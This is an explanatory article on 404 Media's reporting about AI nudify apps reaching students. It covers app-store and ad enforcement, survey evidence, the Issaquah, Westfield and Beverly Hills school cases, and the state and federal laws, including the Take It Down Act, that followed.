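# 404 Media's reporting on AI-generated nude images of students in schools

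## 404 Media, nudify apps and how students come across them

Nudify apps, or "undress" apps, are apps and websites that use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Since 2023, students in many schools have used them on ordinary photographs of their classmates. The resulting images are a kind of deepfake, which is any image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. Schools and police have handled the cases in very different ways, and some cases arose before lawmakers had passed any law specifically for such images.

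The news site 404 Media has covered both the schools and the companies whose ads and app stores bring the apps to teenagers. Four journalists, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, founded the site in 2023 and own it. Some of its articles are behind a paywall. The work that bears most directly on schools is as follows:

- In 2024 the site published an account of a police report on Issaquah High School in Washington state.
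- In April 2024 Maiberg wrote 404 Media's *Instagram Advertises Nonconsensual AI Nude Apps* and, soon afterwards, a follow-up on Apple's App Store.
- In August 2024 Maiberg reported that Google Search led users to nudify apps and earned money from their ads. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* followed in September.
- By January 2025 the site had returned to Meta's advertising business with 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*.
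- In 2025 it covered a Stanford study of how schools respond.
- In 2026 Cole wrote about app stores that steer users to nudify apps (April) and investigated Radnor High School in Pennsylvania for 404 Media.

### What the apps take in and put out

A nudify app works from one ordinary photograph. NCMEC's *Back-to-School Checklist* (2026), a notice to parents from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, mentions pictures from social media, a school event and a friend's phone. No software can recover from a photograph what is under a person's clothes, so an image model fabricates a plausible body from patterns in its training pictures. The person's real face stays recognisable. Face-swap apps reach a similar result by putting one person's face on another person's body.

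Earlier methods of faking nude photographs were crude, and realistic results took a good deal of time and technical skill, according to *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit. Generative AI removed most of that effort. The change was still recent when the first school cases came to light. In Fortune (2023), Santiago Lakatos, an analyst at the research firm Graphika, contrasted the realistic new images with the often blurry deepfakes of earlier years. Graphika pointed to open-source image models, which app developers can use for free. Users pay little too. One service charged $29.99 for images that took a few clicks, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. A student who has never taken or sent an intimate picture can become the subject of one, and may not know that it exists.

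An AI-generated nude image of a student may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), nonconsensual intimate imagery, or both. CSAM is sexually explicit imagery of a minor, and US federal law can cover realistic AI-made images of an identifiable child. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is a broader term that includes real or fake nude or sexual images of a person of any age, made or shared without that person's consent.

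### The Instagram and App Store stories

Maiberg began the April 2024 investigation by searching the Ad Library, a public tool from Instagram's owner, Meta, that shows which ads ran on its platforms, when they ran and who paid for them. The search turned up ads for five services, of which two were websites and three were apps that anyone could download from Apple's App Store. Stanley, in *Should creators be concerned about Instagram's AI developments?*, singled out one ad that set a celebrity's picture beside an offer to undress "any girl" for free.

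The library also showed that Meta had taken down several of these ads before. Many others, including some for the best-known services of this kind, stayed up until Maiberg asked Meta for comment. Meta then deleted the ads Maiberg had flagged. Apple had not replied when the story came out on April 22. According to iMore's *Apple yanks multiple AI nude-generating apps from the iPhone's App Store*, Apple contacted Maiberg after publication to ask for more information, and a day later confirmed that it had removed three apps.

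In its follow-up, 404 Media concluded that Apple and Google seemed readier to act than in the past. Google had recently removed a face-swap app that advertised on pornography sites, which MacTech's *Apple removes nonconsensual AI nude apps from its App Store* (2024) also reports. 404 Media also concluded that Apple, which removed the apps only once it had links to them, "was not able to find the apps that violated its policy itself". This is an inference, since Apple may have known about the apps and given them low priority, though that would hardly reflect better on its review process.

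The sequence shows that the rules existed and that enforcement worked after a complaint, but the screening beforehand failed. Meta had accepted money for ads that stated their purpose openly, and Apple had let three of the advertised products into its store. Maiberg was looking for violations and did not draw a sample of ads or apps, so we cannot tell from the story what share of them gets past screening.

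Google had responded similarly in December 2023, when Fortune reported that one nudify app had paid for sponsored content on YouTube. A spokesperson said the company does not allow ads with sexually explicit content and had reviewed the ones in question. Despite the April 2024 deletions at Meta, 404 Media had found active Instagram ads by January 2025 that showed users how to make a nude image from a paused frame of a woman's video. In 2026 Indicator, a publication on online deception, reported in *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* that Meta was still running ads for a tool Indicator had flagged several times.

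### The supply of apps in 2026

More than two years after Apple's removals, teenagers could still find these products in mainstream app stores. CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* (2026) reports that 19 of the 70 apps its reporters tested in August 2026 produced explicit images. That is just over a quarter, though the share across the stores as a whole may differ.

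The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that studies large technology companies, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for nudify apps. Its April 2026 report, *Dangerous by Design*, covers the top ten results for each of several searches, a total of 46 different apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. The researchers tried only the free features of each app, using AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. About 40% of the apps could produce a nude or near-nude image. Some of the results were paid placements, so the stores were also selling advertising to these apps.

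In October, for *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project examined age limits by setting up four test accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. The accounts had access to 135 apps in all, and the controls made little difference. When Apple and Google later removed apps from their stores, the copies already on the test phones kept working.

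EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the 135 apps include some that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie, as well as apps that generated nudity. The group also reports a total of 5.5 billion downloads for them. That total counts everyone who installed an app for any purpose, so it doesn't measure how many people made fake nudes.

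Both companies ban these products. Apple says that apps designed to generate pornographic or "nudification" content have always broken its guidelines and that it proactively rejects them, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (July 2026). Google Play's rules, as quoted by 9to5Mac, bar depictions of sexual nudity and apps that "claim to undress people", even when the developer labels them as a prank.

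Developers can easily get around a rule about what an app claims by leaving the claim out. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested by hand 155 face-swap apps that developers had marketed as playful photo editors. Of these, 109 (70%) could create nonconsensual intimate imagery, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Priyadarshini (2026), in *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking*, reported on an investigation that found explicit generators inside hundreds of apps that looked like pet photo editors or language tutors. Most of these apps would pass a review based only on their store descriptions.

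Apple and Google still tend to remove apps after outsiders complain. When Cole asked about the April findings for 404 Media, a Google spokesperson said that Google Play does not allow apps with sexual content and that enforcement was continuing. Google had by then suspended many of the apps the researchers identified. In July the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps, was closing the accounts behind them and had warned four more developers. The October report led Google to suspend more apps. This time Apple also tightened its review guidelines, according to the South Korean report *애플·구글 앱장터서 부모 통제 켠 13세 계정이 누디파이 앱 135개 내려받았다* (송, 2026), though age ratings in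 the stores still depended on what developers declared about their own apps.

A 2025 Thorn survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 provides a little direct evidence on how young people find the tools. Only 24 respondents (2%) said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Of these, 71% had learned of the technology through social media and 53% through search engines, and 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store. Thorn treats these figures as only a rough indication. They fit what Maiberg found in the Ad Library, and they suggest that ad review and app review matter more than they would if users had to seek out obscure websites.

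### How common the practice is

The figure news reports quoted most in the early period comes from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2023* (2024). In November 2023 Thorn asked 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17 whether, to the best of their knowledge, any friends or classmates had ever used AI tools to generate nudes of other kids. Eleven percent said yes, 80% said no and 10% preferred not to say. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers* (2024) reported this as a range from one in nine students to as many as one in five. The upper end assumes that everyone who declined to answer would otherwise have said yes, which is possible but unlikely.

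Those answers are now three years old, and Thorn has not published a direct follow-up. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) combines deepfake nudes with sexual extortion, the sharing of real nudes and other online sexual experiences in a single measure. Its headline figure of 45% of teens is therefore not specific to nudify apps.

The most useful recent survey is *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and media. The nonprofit surveyed 1,314 teens aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. Forty-four percent had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, most of them by accident. Eight percent said they had made such content (11% of boys and 4% of girls), and 18% had made it or knew someone who had.

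These percentages cover much more than fake nudes of classmates. The survey's definition of sexual content includes people in revealing clothing, and the subjects include celebrities and fictional characters. A result closer to the school cases is that 24% of teens who had seen AI-generated sexual content had seen it of themselves or people they knew, which is roughly a tenth of the whole sample. The participants came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys. Weighting can correct for age or region, but it cannot fully correct for other ways volunteers differ from non-volunteers, and the published margin of error of 2.7 points does not include this remaining bias.

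In a 2026 PLOS One study led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, 55.3% of 557 US teens said they had created at least one "nudified" image, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is about seven times the Common Sense figure. The gap probably comes from differences in how each team recruited teens, how the teens understood the question and how honestly they answered. A looser definition cannot explain it, because Common Sense asked about the broader category. Until the cause is clear, neither percentage is reliable enough to quote alone.

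In Thorn's 2025 study, 6% of respondents said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 13% said they knew someone who had been targeted while under 18. The true share of targets may be higher. About a quarter of the 24 people who admitted making such images had never shown them to anyone, so the people pictured would not have known to report them.

The other kind of evidence is a count of known cases. In 2026 Indicator and WIRED published a map of incidents at schools. At launch, it linked to 88 cases in 28 countries, with more than 640 affected children. Indicator says the real number of victims is much larger, partly because many of the articles behind the map omit the number of students involved. It also cites a UNICEF estimate, not limited to schools, of as many as 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries.

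Neither kind of evidence gives a rate of incidents, such as the number of cases per thousand schools per year. An awareness survey counts people who have heard of something. If one student in a school of 1,000 makes a fake image and everyone hears about it, a survey there could record close to 1,000 yes answers for a single incident. If ten students make fake images in secret, it may record none. Thorn's question also covered any time in the past, and the answers could not separate confirmed cases from rumours.

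A count of press reports includes a case only if a victim finds out, someone tells an adult or the police, and a journalist hears of it and publishes. Nobody knows what fraction of incidents gets that far, and the fraction probably changes as reporters and parents pay more attention, so a rising count could reflect more incidents or just more coverage. In 2025 the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* called the prevalence unclear and said the problem did not yet seem to have overwhelmed schools. Calculating a real rate would require a fixed set of schools to record every incident they learn of over a set period, and even that would miss images nobody reports.

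## Issaquah High School: the police report that 404 Media obtained

In February 2024, 404 Media published *What Was She Supposed to Report?* by Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, which shows how a case unfolded inside a school in far more detail than counts of press reports can. The two reporters had obtained a police report on Issaquah High School in suburban Seattle, where students had used a nudify app on photographs of classmates the previous fall. Other outlets had already mentioned the case, but with very few details.

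### What happened in October 2023

According to the police report, a student found the app through TikTok and showed friends how it worked. Students used photographs from Instagram to make fake nudes of about seven girls. They posted some on Snapchat and showed some at the lunch table. PetaPixel's *Police Report Reveals How Deepfake Nude Photos Took Over a High School* (2024), which summarises the 404 Media article, adds that students also shared images by text message and that the people pictured included an adult staff member.

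The Snoqualmie Valley Record, a local newspaper, also covered the police report. Its article *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) reports at least six victims, girls aged 14 and 15, and attributes the images to one 14-year-old boy, while 404 Media refers to several students using the app. The images reportedly reached a second high school, and one witness told police that the boy planned to make more.

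The order of events matters for the dispute that followed:

- Tuesday, October 17 or Wednesday, October 18: School staff hear about the images. Police chief Paula Schwan gave the earlier date in the Issaquah Reporter's *Issaquah teen distributes AI-generated nude photos of female students* (2023), and the school's principal gave the later one.
- Thursday, October 19: The assistant principal interviews the boy. By her account to police, he admitted making some of the images, but she found none on his phone.
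- Friday, October 20: A parent who has learned little from the school files a sex offense report with the Issaquah police. Two more parents also contact the police.
- Monday, October 23: A detective calls the assistant principal, who refuses to hand over the school's documents without a search warrant.
- Tuesday, October 24: Detectives interview students and again tell school officials that they have a duty to report. That afternoon the assistant principal files a report with Child Protective Services (CPS), the state's child-welfare service.

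The school temporarily expelled the boy, who had returned by April 2024.

According to the police report, police learned of the case from three parents, although students had already told school staff. The school had tried to handle the matter internally, and its relations with the police got worse when administrators and detectives disagreed about how to interview students. The report also says the school did not always tell parents promptly. The district said it had notified the families of all students it confirmed were involved, but one mother said in KIRO 7's *No charges as AI-generated nude pictures of female students circulate* that the school had not informed her right away. According to PetaPixel, the district told the suspected victims but only sometimes told their parents.

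The other failure was the school's choice of investigator. 404 Media reports that the school assigned its inquiry to a staff member who was also a victim of one of the fake nudes. This was unfair to the staff member, who had to investigate an offence against themselves. It also weakened the inquiry, because a victim is a witness and cannot easily judge the accused student's actions neutrally.

### The dispute over mandatory reporting

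When the detective asked why the school had not contacted the police, the assistant principal asked "what was she supposed to report", a question 404 Media used in its headline. The detective answered that the assistant principal was a mandatory reporter, whom state law requires to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024), a New York Times article, adds that the detective said this duty covered possible child sexual abuse material.

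The assistant principal also said she had a few more things to do before reporting, and that it had all happened on Friday, which left no time. The detective then asked when she had interviewed the boy, and she said Thursday afternoon.

In its defence, the district cited its lawyers and said that "we are not required to report fake images to the police". It told Singer that it had made the CPS report "out of an abundance of caution".

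Neither side described the law quite correctly. The reporting statute in force that fall, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 26.44.030*, required school personnel who had reasonable cause to believe that a child had suffered abuse or neglect to report it to the police or to the state's child-welfare department, which runs CPS. The district was therefore right that it did not have to call the police, but this would have been true of real images too. Even if a school reported only to the department, the department had to pass reports of alleged sexual abuse on to the police within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency.

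It is less clear whether a fake nude counts as abuse. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 26.44.020* defines abuse to include sexual exploitation, which covers any "obscene or pornographic" photographing, filming or depicting of a child. The word "depicting" supports the detective's view, because a realistic fake nude of an identifiable girl depicts her even though nobody photographed her undressed. It makes no difference that a classmate made the image, because the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AGO 1987 No. 9* (1987), a formal legal opinion, concluded that school officials must report abuse by a fellow student, though not a playground argument that injures nobody.

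The district's reading has some support as well:

- A state child-welfare rule, Washington State Legislature's *WAC 110-30-0030*, gives narrower examples of sexual exploitation, such as causing a child to participate in pornographic activity so that someone can film it. The Issaquah girls had participated in nothing. But the rule introduces its examples with "such actions as", so the list is not complete.
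- The same rule defines sexual abuse partly by reference to sexual offences in the criminal code, as Washington DCYF's *Washington Laws Around Child Abuse and Neglect* explains. In 2023 the criminal code did not mention fabricated images.
- The police told the school that this was sexual abuse, but later asked the prosecutor to charge the boy with cyber harassment, which is not a sex offence.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because staff must report when they have reasonable cause and do not have to predict the eventual charge. In its own procedure, the district told staff that they need not verify abuse before reporting it and encouraged them to call CPS about cases they were unsure of, which they could easily have done on the first day.

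If the duty applied, the report was late. The statute requires a report at the first opportunity and within 48 hours at most. The deadline was Friday if counted from Wednesday, when staff had heard only rumours, or Saturday afternoon if counted from the boy's admission on Thursday afternoon. The assistant principal made the report the following Tuesday.

The detective probably had the better argument about whether the school had to report. A court could still give more weight to the narrower rule, and an administrator who thought fake images fell outside the law would be hard to prosecute, since the crime is knowingly failing to report. The refusal to share documents is also questionable. In an abuse investigation, the statute gives police access to mandatory reporters' relevant records of the child, although whether this includes a school's notes on its own disciplinary inquiry is debatable.

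### The prosecutor's decision

In early November 2023 the police expected charges. Schwan told the Issaquah Reporter that there was "zero indication the prosecutor will not press charges", though the investigation was still open. The police later found probable cause to charge the boy who had admitted making the images with cyber harassment. The offense is a gross misdemeanor with a maximum penalty of 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine, according to InvestigateWest's *Snoqualmie woman charged with cyber harassment*, a report on an unrelated adult case.

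The King County Prosecutor's Office declined to bring charges. Koebler (2024), in *Issaquah court records*, asked the city for the court file and learned that there was none. Because the suspect was a minor, the police had sent the case to the office's juvenile division, which recorded the outcome as "Refused". Neither the city's reply nor the press coverage gives a reason. State law requires prosecutors to tell victims within five days whether they will bring charges in abuse cases that police refer, but it does not require an explanation.

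Debbie Silberman, a lawyer, told KIRO 7 that no state or federal law addressed the creation of deepfake images. Her comment was not the official reason for the refusal, because she was not speaking for the prosecutor and the police were still investigating at the time. A gap in the law is a plausible explanation, but so are weak evidence, the boy's age and the punishment the school had already given him.

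### What Washington's 2024 law changed

On December 20, 2023, two months after the case, state representatives filed *House Bill 1999* in the Washington State Legislature. Both chambers passed the final version unanimously, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it in March 2024.

Until then, Washington's criminal law on sexual depictions of minors covered photographs and material that reproduced a photograph, under the definitions in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.68A.011*. A prosecutor could have argued that an altered Instagram picture still reproduces a photograph, though the defence could have replied that the nude body in it was not the girl's.

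Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024) sets out three changes:

- The existing offences now cover realistic fabricated depictions of an identifiable minor, including those that someone makes with AI.
- A new offence, disclosing fabricated intimate images, protects people of any age. It expressly includes computer-generated intimate body parts that an image presents as those of a real person.
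- People in such images can sue anyone who intentionally discloses them, or threatens to, without consent.

The law does not apply to what students did in 2023. If the same events happened today, it would cover some of them:

| Conduct at Issaquah | Coverage under the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| Posting a classmate's fake nude on Snapchat | Probably a crime, if the prosecutor can prove malice |
| Showing it to friends on a phone at lunch | Doubtful, because "disclosure" centres on transferring a file or making it available over a network |
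| Making it and keeping it | Probably not a crime for a minor when the person pictured is a minor aged 13 or older |
| Posting a fake nude of the adult staff member | The new offence applies, but the ones on depictions of minors do not |

Proving malice could be the main obstacle. A defendant aged 17 or under commits the new offence only by disclosing an image "intentionally and maliciously", and a boy might say that he meant it as a joke. The older offences do not require malice when a minor distributes images of another minor, but for simple nudity, the prosecutor must show that the depiction was for the sexual stimulation of the viewer.

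A first conviction for the new offence is a gross misdemeanor, the same level as cyber harassment, the offence the police had chosen. Prosecutors now have an offence that plainly fits a fake nude, but they can still refuse a case for other reasons.

The legislature did not directly settle the dispute between the detective and the district. House Bill 1999 did not propose amending the chapter on reporting child abuse, and the summary of Washington law in Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Definitions of Child Abuse and Neglect* still uses the word "depicting" and does not mention fabricated images. But the change in the law may have settled much of the dispute indirectly, because distributing a fake nude of a minor can now be an offence under the same provisions as distributing a real one. It would therefore be harder for a district's lawyers to argue that there is nothing to report.

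### How far the police report can be trusted

A police report is good evidence of when parents called, whom detectives interviewed and what the police thought of the school, but weaker evidence of what other people said. The assistant principal would have said "I" when she asked what she was supposed to report, so the question as written is the detective's paraphrase. The paraphrase may be fair, but she could have asked it in any tone from defiance to real confusion, and the detective was in a dispute with her at the time. Probable cause was also a police judgment, and no court tested it in this case.

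404 Media relied on more than the police report. *AI "nude" app incident* (Haskins, 2024), a records request by another journalist, includes a police department reply saying that the city clerk had also given 404 Media's Koebler a file with emails about the case.

404 Media did not publish the full report because, even with redactions, it contained enough information to identify individual students. This was a sound decision, since the girls had already lost control of pictures of themselves. But without the full report, readers cannot check how the reporters selected and quoted from it.

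Singer obtained the police report for The New York Times through a separate public records request. The Times article matches 404 Media's on the detective's question, the assistant principal's response and the school's failure to report to the police, and it also describes the later CPS report. The match confirms that 404 Media quoted the document accurately, but not that the conversation happened as described, because both outlets relied on the same detective's account.

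Singer does not mention the staff member who led the investigation. The Snoqualmie Valley Record reports that a school official was allegedly among the people pictured, but not that this official led the investigation. The claim that the same person did both therefore rests on 404 Media's reading of the documents.

In *A Deepfake Nightmare + Vibrator Malware*, a podcast episode about the story, 404 Media concluded more broadly that "we're simply not ready for what deepfakes will mean for ordinary people". One school's case is not enough to establish that, but Issaquah is a clear example of administrators and police who had not agreed in advance on what to do.

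The school district's records are more likely to contain the administrators' account. Haskins also requested those records, and the district released two batches.

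## Westfield and Beverly Hills: two schools that responded differently

Girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey reported fake nudes of students to administrators in October 2023, the same week that staff at Issaquah heard about a similar case. Four months later, another case occurred at Beverly Vista Middle School in Beverly Hills, California. Westfield said little in public and reportedly suspended one boy for a day or two. The Beverly Hills district wrote to all its families and expelled five students.

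404 Media does not appear to have published an article on either the Westfield or the Beverly Hills case. The Wall Street Journal's *Fake Nudes of Real Students Cause an Uproar* (2023) broke the Westfield story. NBC News' *A Beverly Hills middle school is investigating AI-made nude photos of students* (2024) is a main early account of the Beverly Hills case, and Singer later documented both schools for The New York Times. 404 Media's work is linked to the two cases only because NBC News cited its Issaquah story as an example of a case that ended without charges. None of these outlets quotes a police file on either case, so the public record consists largely of district statements, parents' accounts and one family's lawsuit.

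### Westfield, New Jersey

In the lawsuit she filed in 2024, one of the girls alleged that a boy asked to connect with her private Instagram account in the summer of 2023. After she accepted, she said, he copied photographs of her and several other girls, used an AI app to turn the photographs into fake nudes and shared them in a Snapchat group. These are one side's allegations, but the school's principal also told parents that the sharing took place over the summer, according to Axios' *Teens exploited by fake nudes illustrate threat of unregulated AI*.

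The school apparently heard nothing until October. One mother told The Wall Street Journal that on Monday, October 16, sophomore boys were whispering among themselves. That Friday, one of them told some of the girls why, and girls went to administrators, who began interviewing boys.

Administrators called Francesca Mani, then 14, and other girls to the office by name over the school intercom, but took the boys out of class quietly. In CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image*, Mani called the announcement "a major violation of our privacy". Rumours about the images had already reached her history class, so the announcement in effect told the whole school who the victims were.

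That afternoon the principal, Mary Asfendis, emailed parents. She described "a very serious incident" but also "a situation that resulted in widespread misinformation", and said the school believed that any images had been deleted and were no longer circulating. It is hard to see how the school could have known this. The district would not say whether its staff had looked at the images. The police had not seen them, according to a person familiar with the investigation, and neither had the families The Wall Street Journal interviewed. Administrators had told several girls, based on what boys had said, that they were among those pictured.

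The report of a suspension comes from Francesca's mother, Dorota Mani, who said administrators told her the accused boy was out of school for one or two days. The district has not confirmed the suspension. At a group counselling session, some girls said they were uncomfortable attending school with someone they believed had made the images. In a local Facebook group, some parents called for harsh punishment, while others considered the images a youthful mistake that people should forgive.

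The district said that it had opened an "immediate investigation", notified and consulted the police at once, and provided counselling to the whole sophomore class. Its superintendent, Raymond González, said that all school districts were grappling with AI. Unlike Issaquah, Westfield had gone to the police promptly. The families' complaints were mostly about the months that followed. Dorota Mani and other parents had filed harassment complaints in the fall, and in late March 2024 she told the school board that the school had still given parents no official report. By the end of that year the district had revised its harassment and bullying policy to cover AI, a change the Manis say they had requested for months.

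Calling the police early did not lead to charges. Four families filed police reports, and a state senator, Jon Bramnick, asked the county prosecutor to look into the case. According to the lawsuit, quoted in *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024), the families learned in January 2024 that the information the school had gathered "could not be used to support the investigation" and that potential witnesses would not talk to the police or give them access to their devices. The quoted passage does not say why the school's information was unusable, but if the images really were gone by October 20, as the principal hoped, the best evidence no longer existed.

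### Beverly Hills, California

Students told administrators at Beverly Vista about the images on a Wednesday in late February 2024, according to a district email quoted in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *AI-generated nude photos of students circulate at middle school in Beverly Hills*. The girls pictured were 12 and 13. Superintendent Michael Bregy told NBC News that the images put students' faces on nude bodies, which suggests a face-swap tool, though the district did not explain how it knew the students had used AI.

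By the end of the week the district had called the police. It also sent a message with the subject line "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence" to all parents and staff and to middle and high school students. In it, the district asked for information and warned that any student who created, spread or possessed such images would face discipline, which could include a recommendation for expulsion. Threatening to punish possession may have been a mistake, because it gave students who had received an image a reason not to report it.

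The following Monday the principal, Kelly Skon, spoke with almost all of the students. The Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills middle school rocked by AI-generated nude images of students* reports that she advised them to keep their social media accounts private and not to let strangers follow them. The advice is sensible against strangers, but it would not have helped at Westfield, where the girl who later sued already had a private account and had let the boy, a classmate, follow it.

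The district removed the accused students from school while it investigated. On March 6, two weeks after the first reports, the school board voted to expel five eighth graders. A day later the district said that the images had victimised 16 students and that the five had been "egregiously involved", according to KFI AM 640's *BH School Officials Say 16 Students Victimized by AI-Generated Nude Photos* (2024). KNX News' *5 Beverly Hills students expelled for involvement in AI nude photos* reports that the board approved the expulsions as stipulated agreements, in which the family accepts the expulsion without a contested hearing. This makes the process faster, but nobody tests the evidence. Bregy told Singer that he and other school leaders wanted to set a national precedent.

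No report of how the police inquiry ended has come to light. In February, police lieutenant Andrew Myers told NBC News that a "noncriminal investigation" was under way and that he could share nothing more because it involved juveniles. In March, the district said the inquiry was continuing.

### What confidentiality leaves unknown

Both districts cited student confidentiality when reporters asked about discipline. Westfield also would not say how many students were involved. Scientific American's *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke*, a 2024 column by a researcher on AI and child safety, gives a reported figure of more than 30 girls.

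| Question | Westfield | Beverly Hills |
|---|---|---|
| How many students did the images show? | Not disclosed | 16 |
| How did the school punish those responsible? | Not disclosed; a suspension of one or two days by a parent's account | Five expulsions |
| Did the punished students make the images? | Not disclosed | The district told Singer that state law barred it from confirming this |
| What did the police inquiry lead to? | No charges | Not reported |

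The Beverly Hills district was less consistent than the table suggests. In the same week that the board expelled five students, the district described five students as egregiously involved. It later would not confirm to Singer that the expelled students had made the images.

The schools therefore differed less than the headlines suggest. Both districts say they contacted the police promptly. They differed in how openly they spoke to families and, if Dorota Mani's account is right, in how severely they punished students. Neither district has published anything about later incidents or how the girls fared, so there is no evidence on which punishment worked better. The Scientific American column argues that restorative justice, in which the accused student hears from the victims and takes responsibility for repairing the harm, could do more good than expulsion or prosecution. It concedes that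 this approach is not easy. A girl who does not want to share a classroom with the boy may not want to join a discussion circle with him either.

### Which laws applied at the time

Federal law on CSAM already covered altered images of a real, recognisable child, but only if they showed "sexually explicit conduct". Yiota Souras, the chief legal officer of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, told CBS News that some images from nudify sites may not meet that definition. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told NBC News that not every nude depiction of a child is legally pornographic, so the legality of the Beverly Hills images depended on details that nobody had published.

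In New Jersey, Bramnick was still trying to find out in November 2023 whether any existing law made AI-generated nude images a crime. California had no criminal law specifically against sexual deepfakes. Since 2020, it had let victims sue the people who made and distributed them, with damages of up to $150,000 for malicious conduct, but NBC News could not establish whether anyone had won damages.

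The lack of charges at Westfield probably had less to do with missing laws than it seems. According to the lawsuit, no one was charged because of problems with evidence and uncooperative witnesses, and a clearer law would not have given police access to anyone's phone. Shane Vogt, the lawyer for the girl who sued, told Indicator that police and others often said current law did not cover these images, but that his research showed it did.

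### Francesca Mani's campaign and the new state laws

Francesca and Dorota Mani began speaking publicly soon after the incident, and by December 2023 Fortune (2023) had carried an Associated Press report on their campaign. They asked for school policies as well as laws. Francesca told Singer that students like her "would have been protected" if the school had had AI policies. A policy might not have stopped the boy, but it could easily have spared the girls from being called over the intercom. Francesca also worked with New Jersey congressman Tom Kean Jr. on a federal bill.

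New Jersey passed its own law in 2025. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reports that making or distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent is now a third-degree offence there, punishable by prison time and a fine of up to $30,000. Because the law covers making an image, it is broader than laws that apply only once someone shares one.

California later changed its laws, but the changes do not apply to what the students had already done. In 2024, Assembly Bill 1831 extended the state's child-pornography offences to AI-generated material, and Senate Bill 926 made it a crime to make and distribute realistic fake intimate images that cause the person pictured serious emotional distress. In 2025, Assembly Bill 621 widened the right to sue over such images, allowing suits against people who knowingly help others produce or spread them.

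### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Donald Trump signed it on May 19 with Francesca Mani among the guests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images on request.

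The Act sets separate rules for images of minors. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that publishing it caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. For a fake image of a minor, they must show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is three years for images of minors and two for images of adults. The Act also covers threats to publish.

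The definition of an intimate image includes nudity, so prosecutors no longer need to prove sexually explicit conduct. That closes the gap Souras and Franks described. Posting a fake nude to a Snapchat group, as the boy at Westfield allegedly did, would probably qualify if prosecutors could prove his intent. Making an image without sharing it would not, because the federal offence is publication. Federal prosecutors also rarely bring cases against minors, so the criminal part may matter more for adult offenders. The first person convicted under the Act, in April 2026, was a 37-year-old man, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group that campaigned for the Act. NCOSE also reports that the government has seized the domains of two websites that spread sexual deepfakes.

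The removal rule took effect a year after the signing. Platforms must take down an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a memo from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, notes that many social media platforms had already banned such images, so the main change for them is a deadline backed by a penalty. That deadline could make a real difference. One parent told CBS News that it took more than eight months to get the Snapchat accounts that shared AI nudes taken down, though Snapchat said it could not find her request.

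The rule would have helped the girls at Westfield less, because a request has to include information that helps the platform locate the image, and Francesca Mani never saw the one of her.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rule. It began enforcing it on May 19, 2026, by opening a website for complaints, and had written to 15 large companies, including Snapchat, Meta and Apple, the week before (FTC, 2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools (FTC, 2026). Each violation could cost those companies up to $53,088.

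In these letters, the FTC objected that the companies give victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms, which a company could in principle fix by adding a request form. The agency did not treat the tools themselves as illegal, and it wrote that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered. The FTC does not appear to have sued any company under the Act so far.

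### The objection that platforms will remove too much

The Act passed the House with only two votes against, one of them from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* lists critics from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation who shared his concern about protected speech. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery does serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

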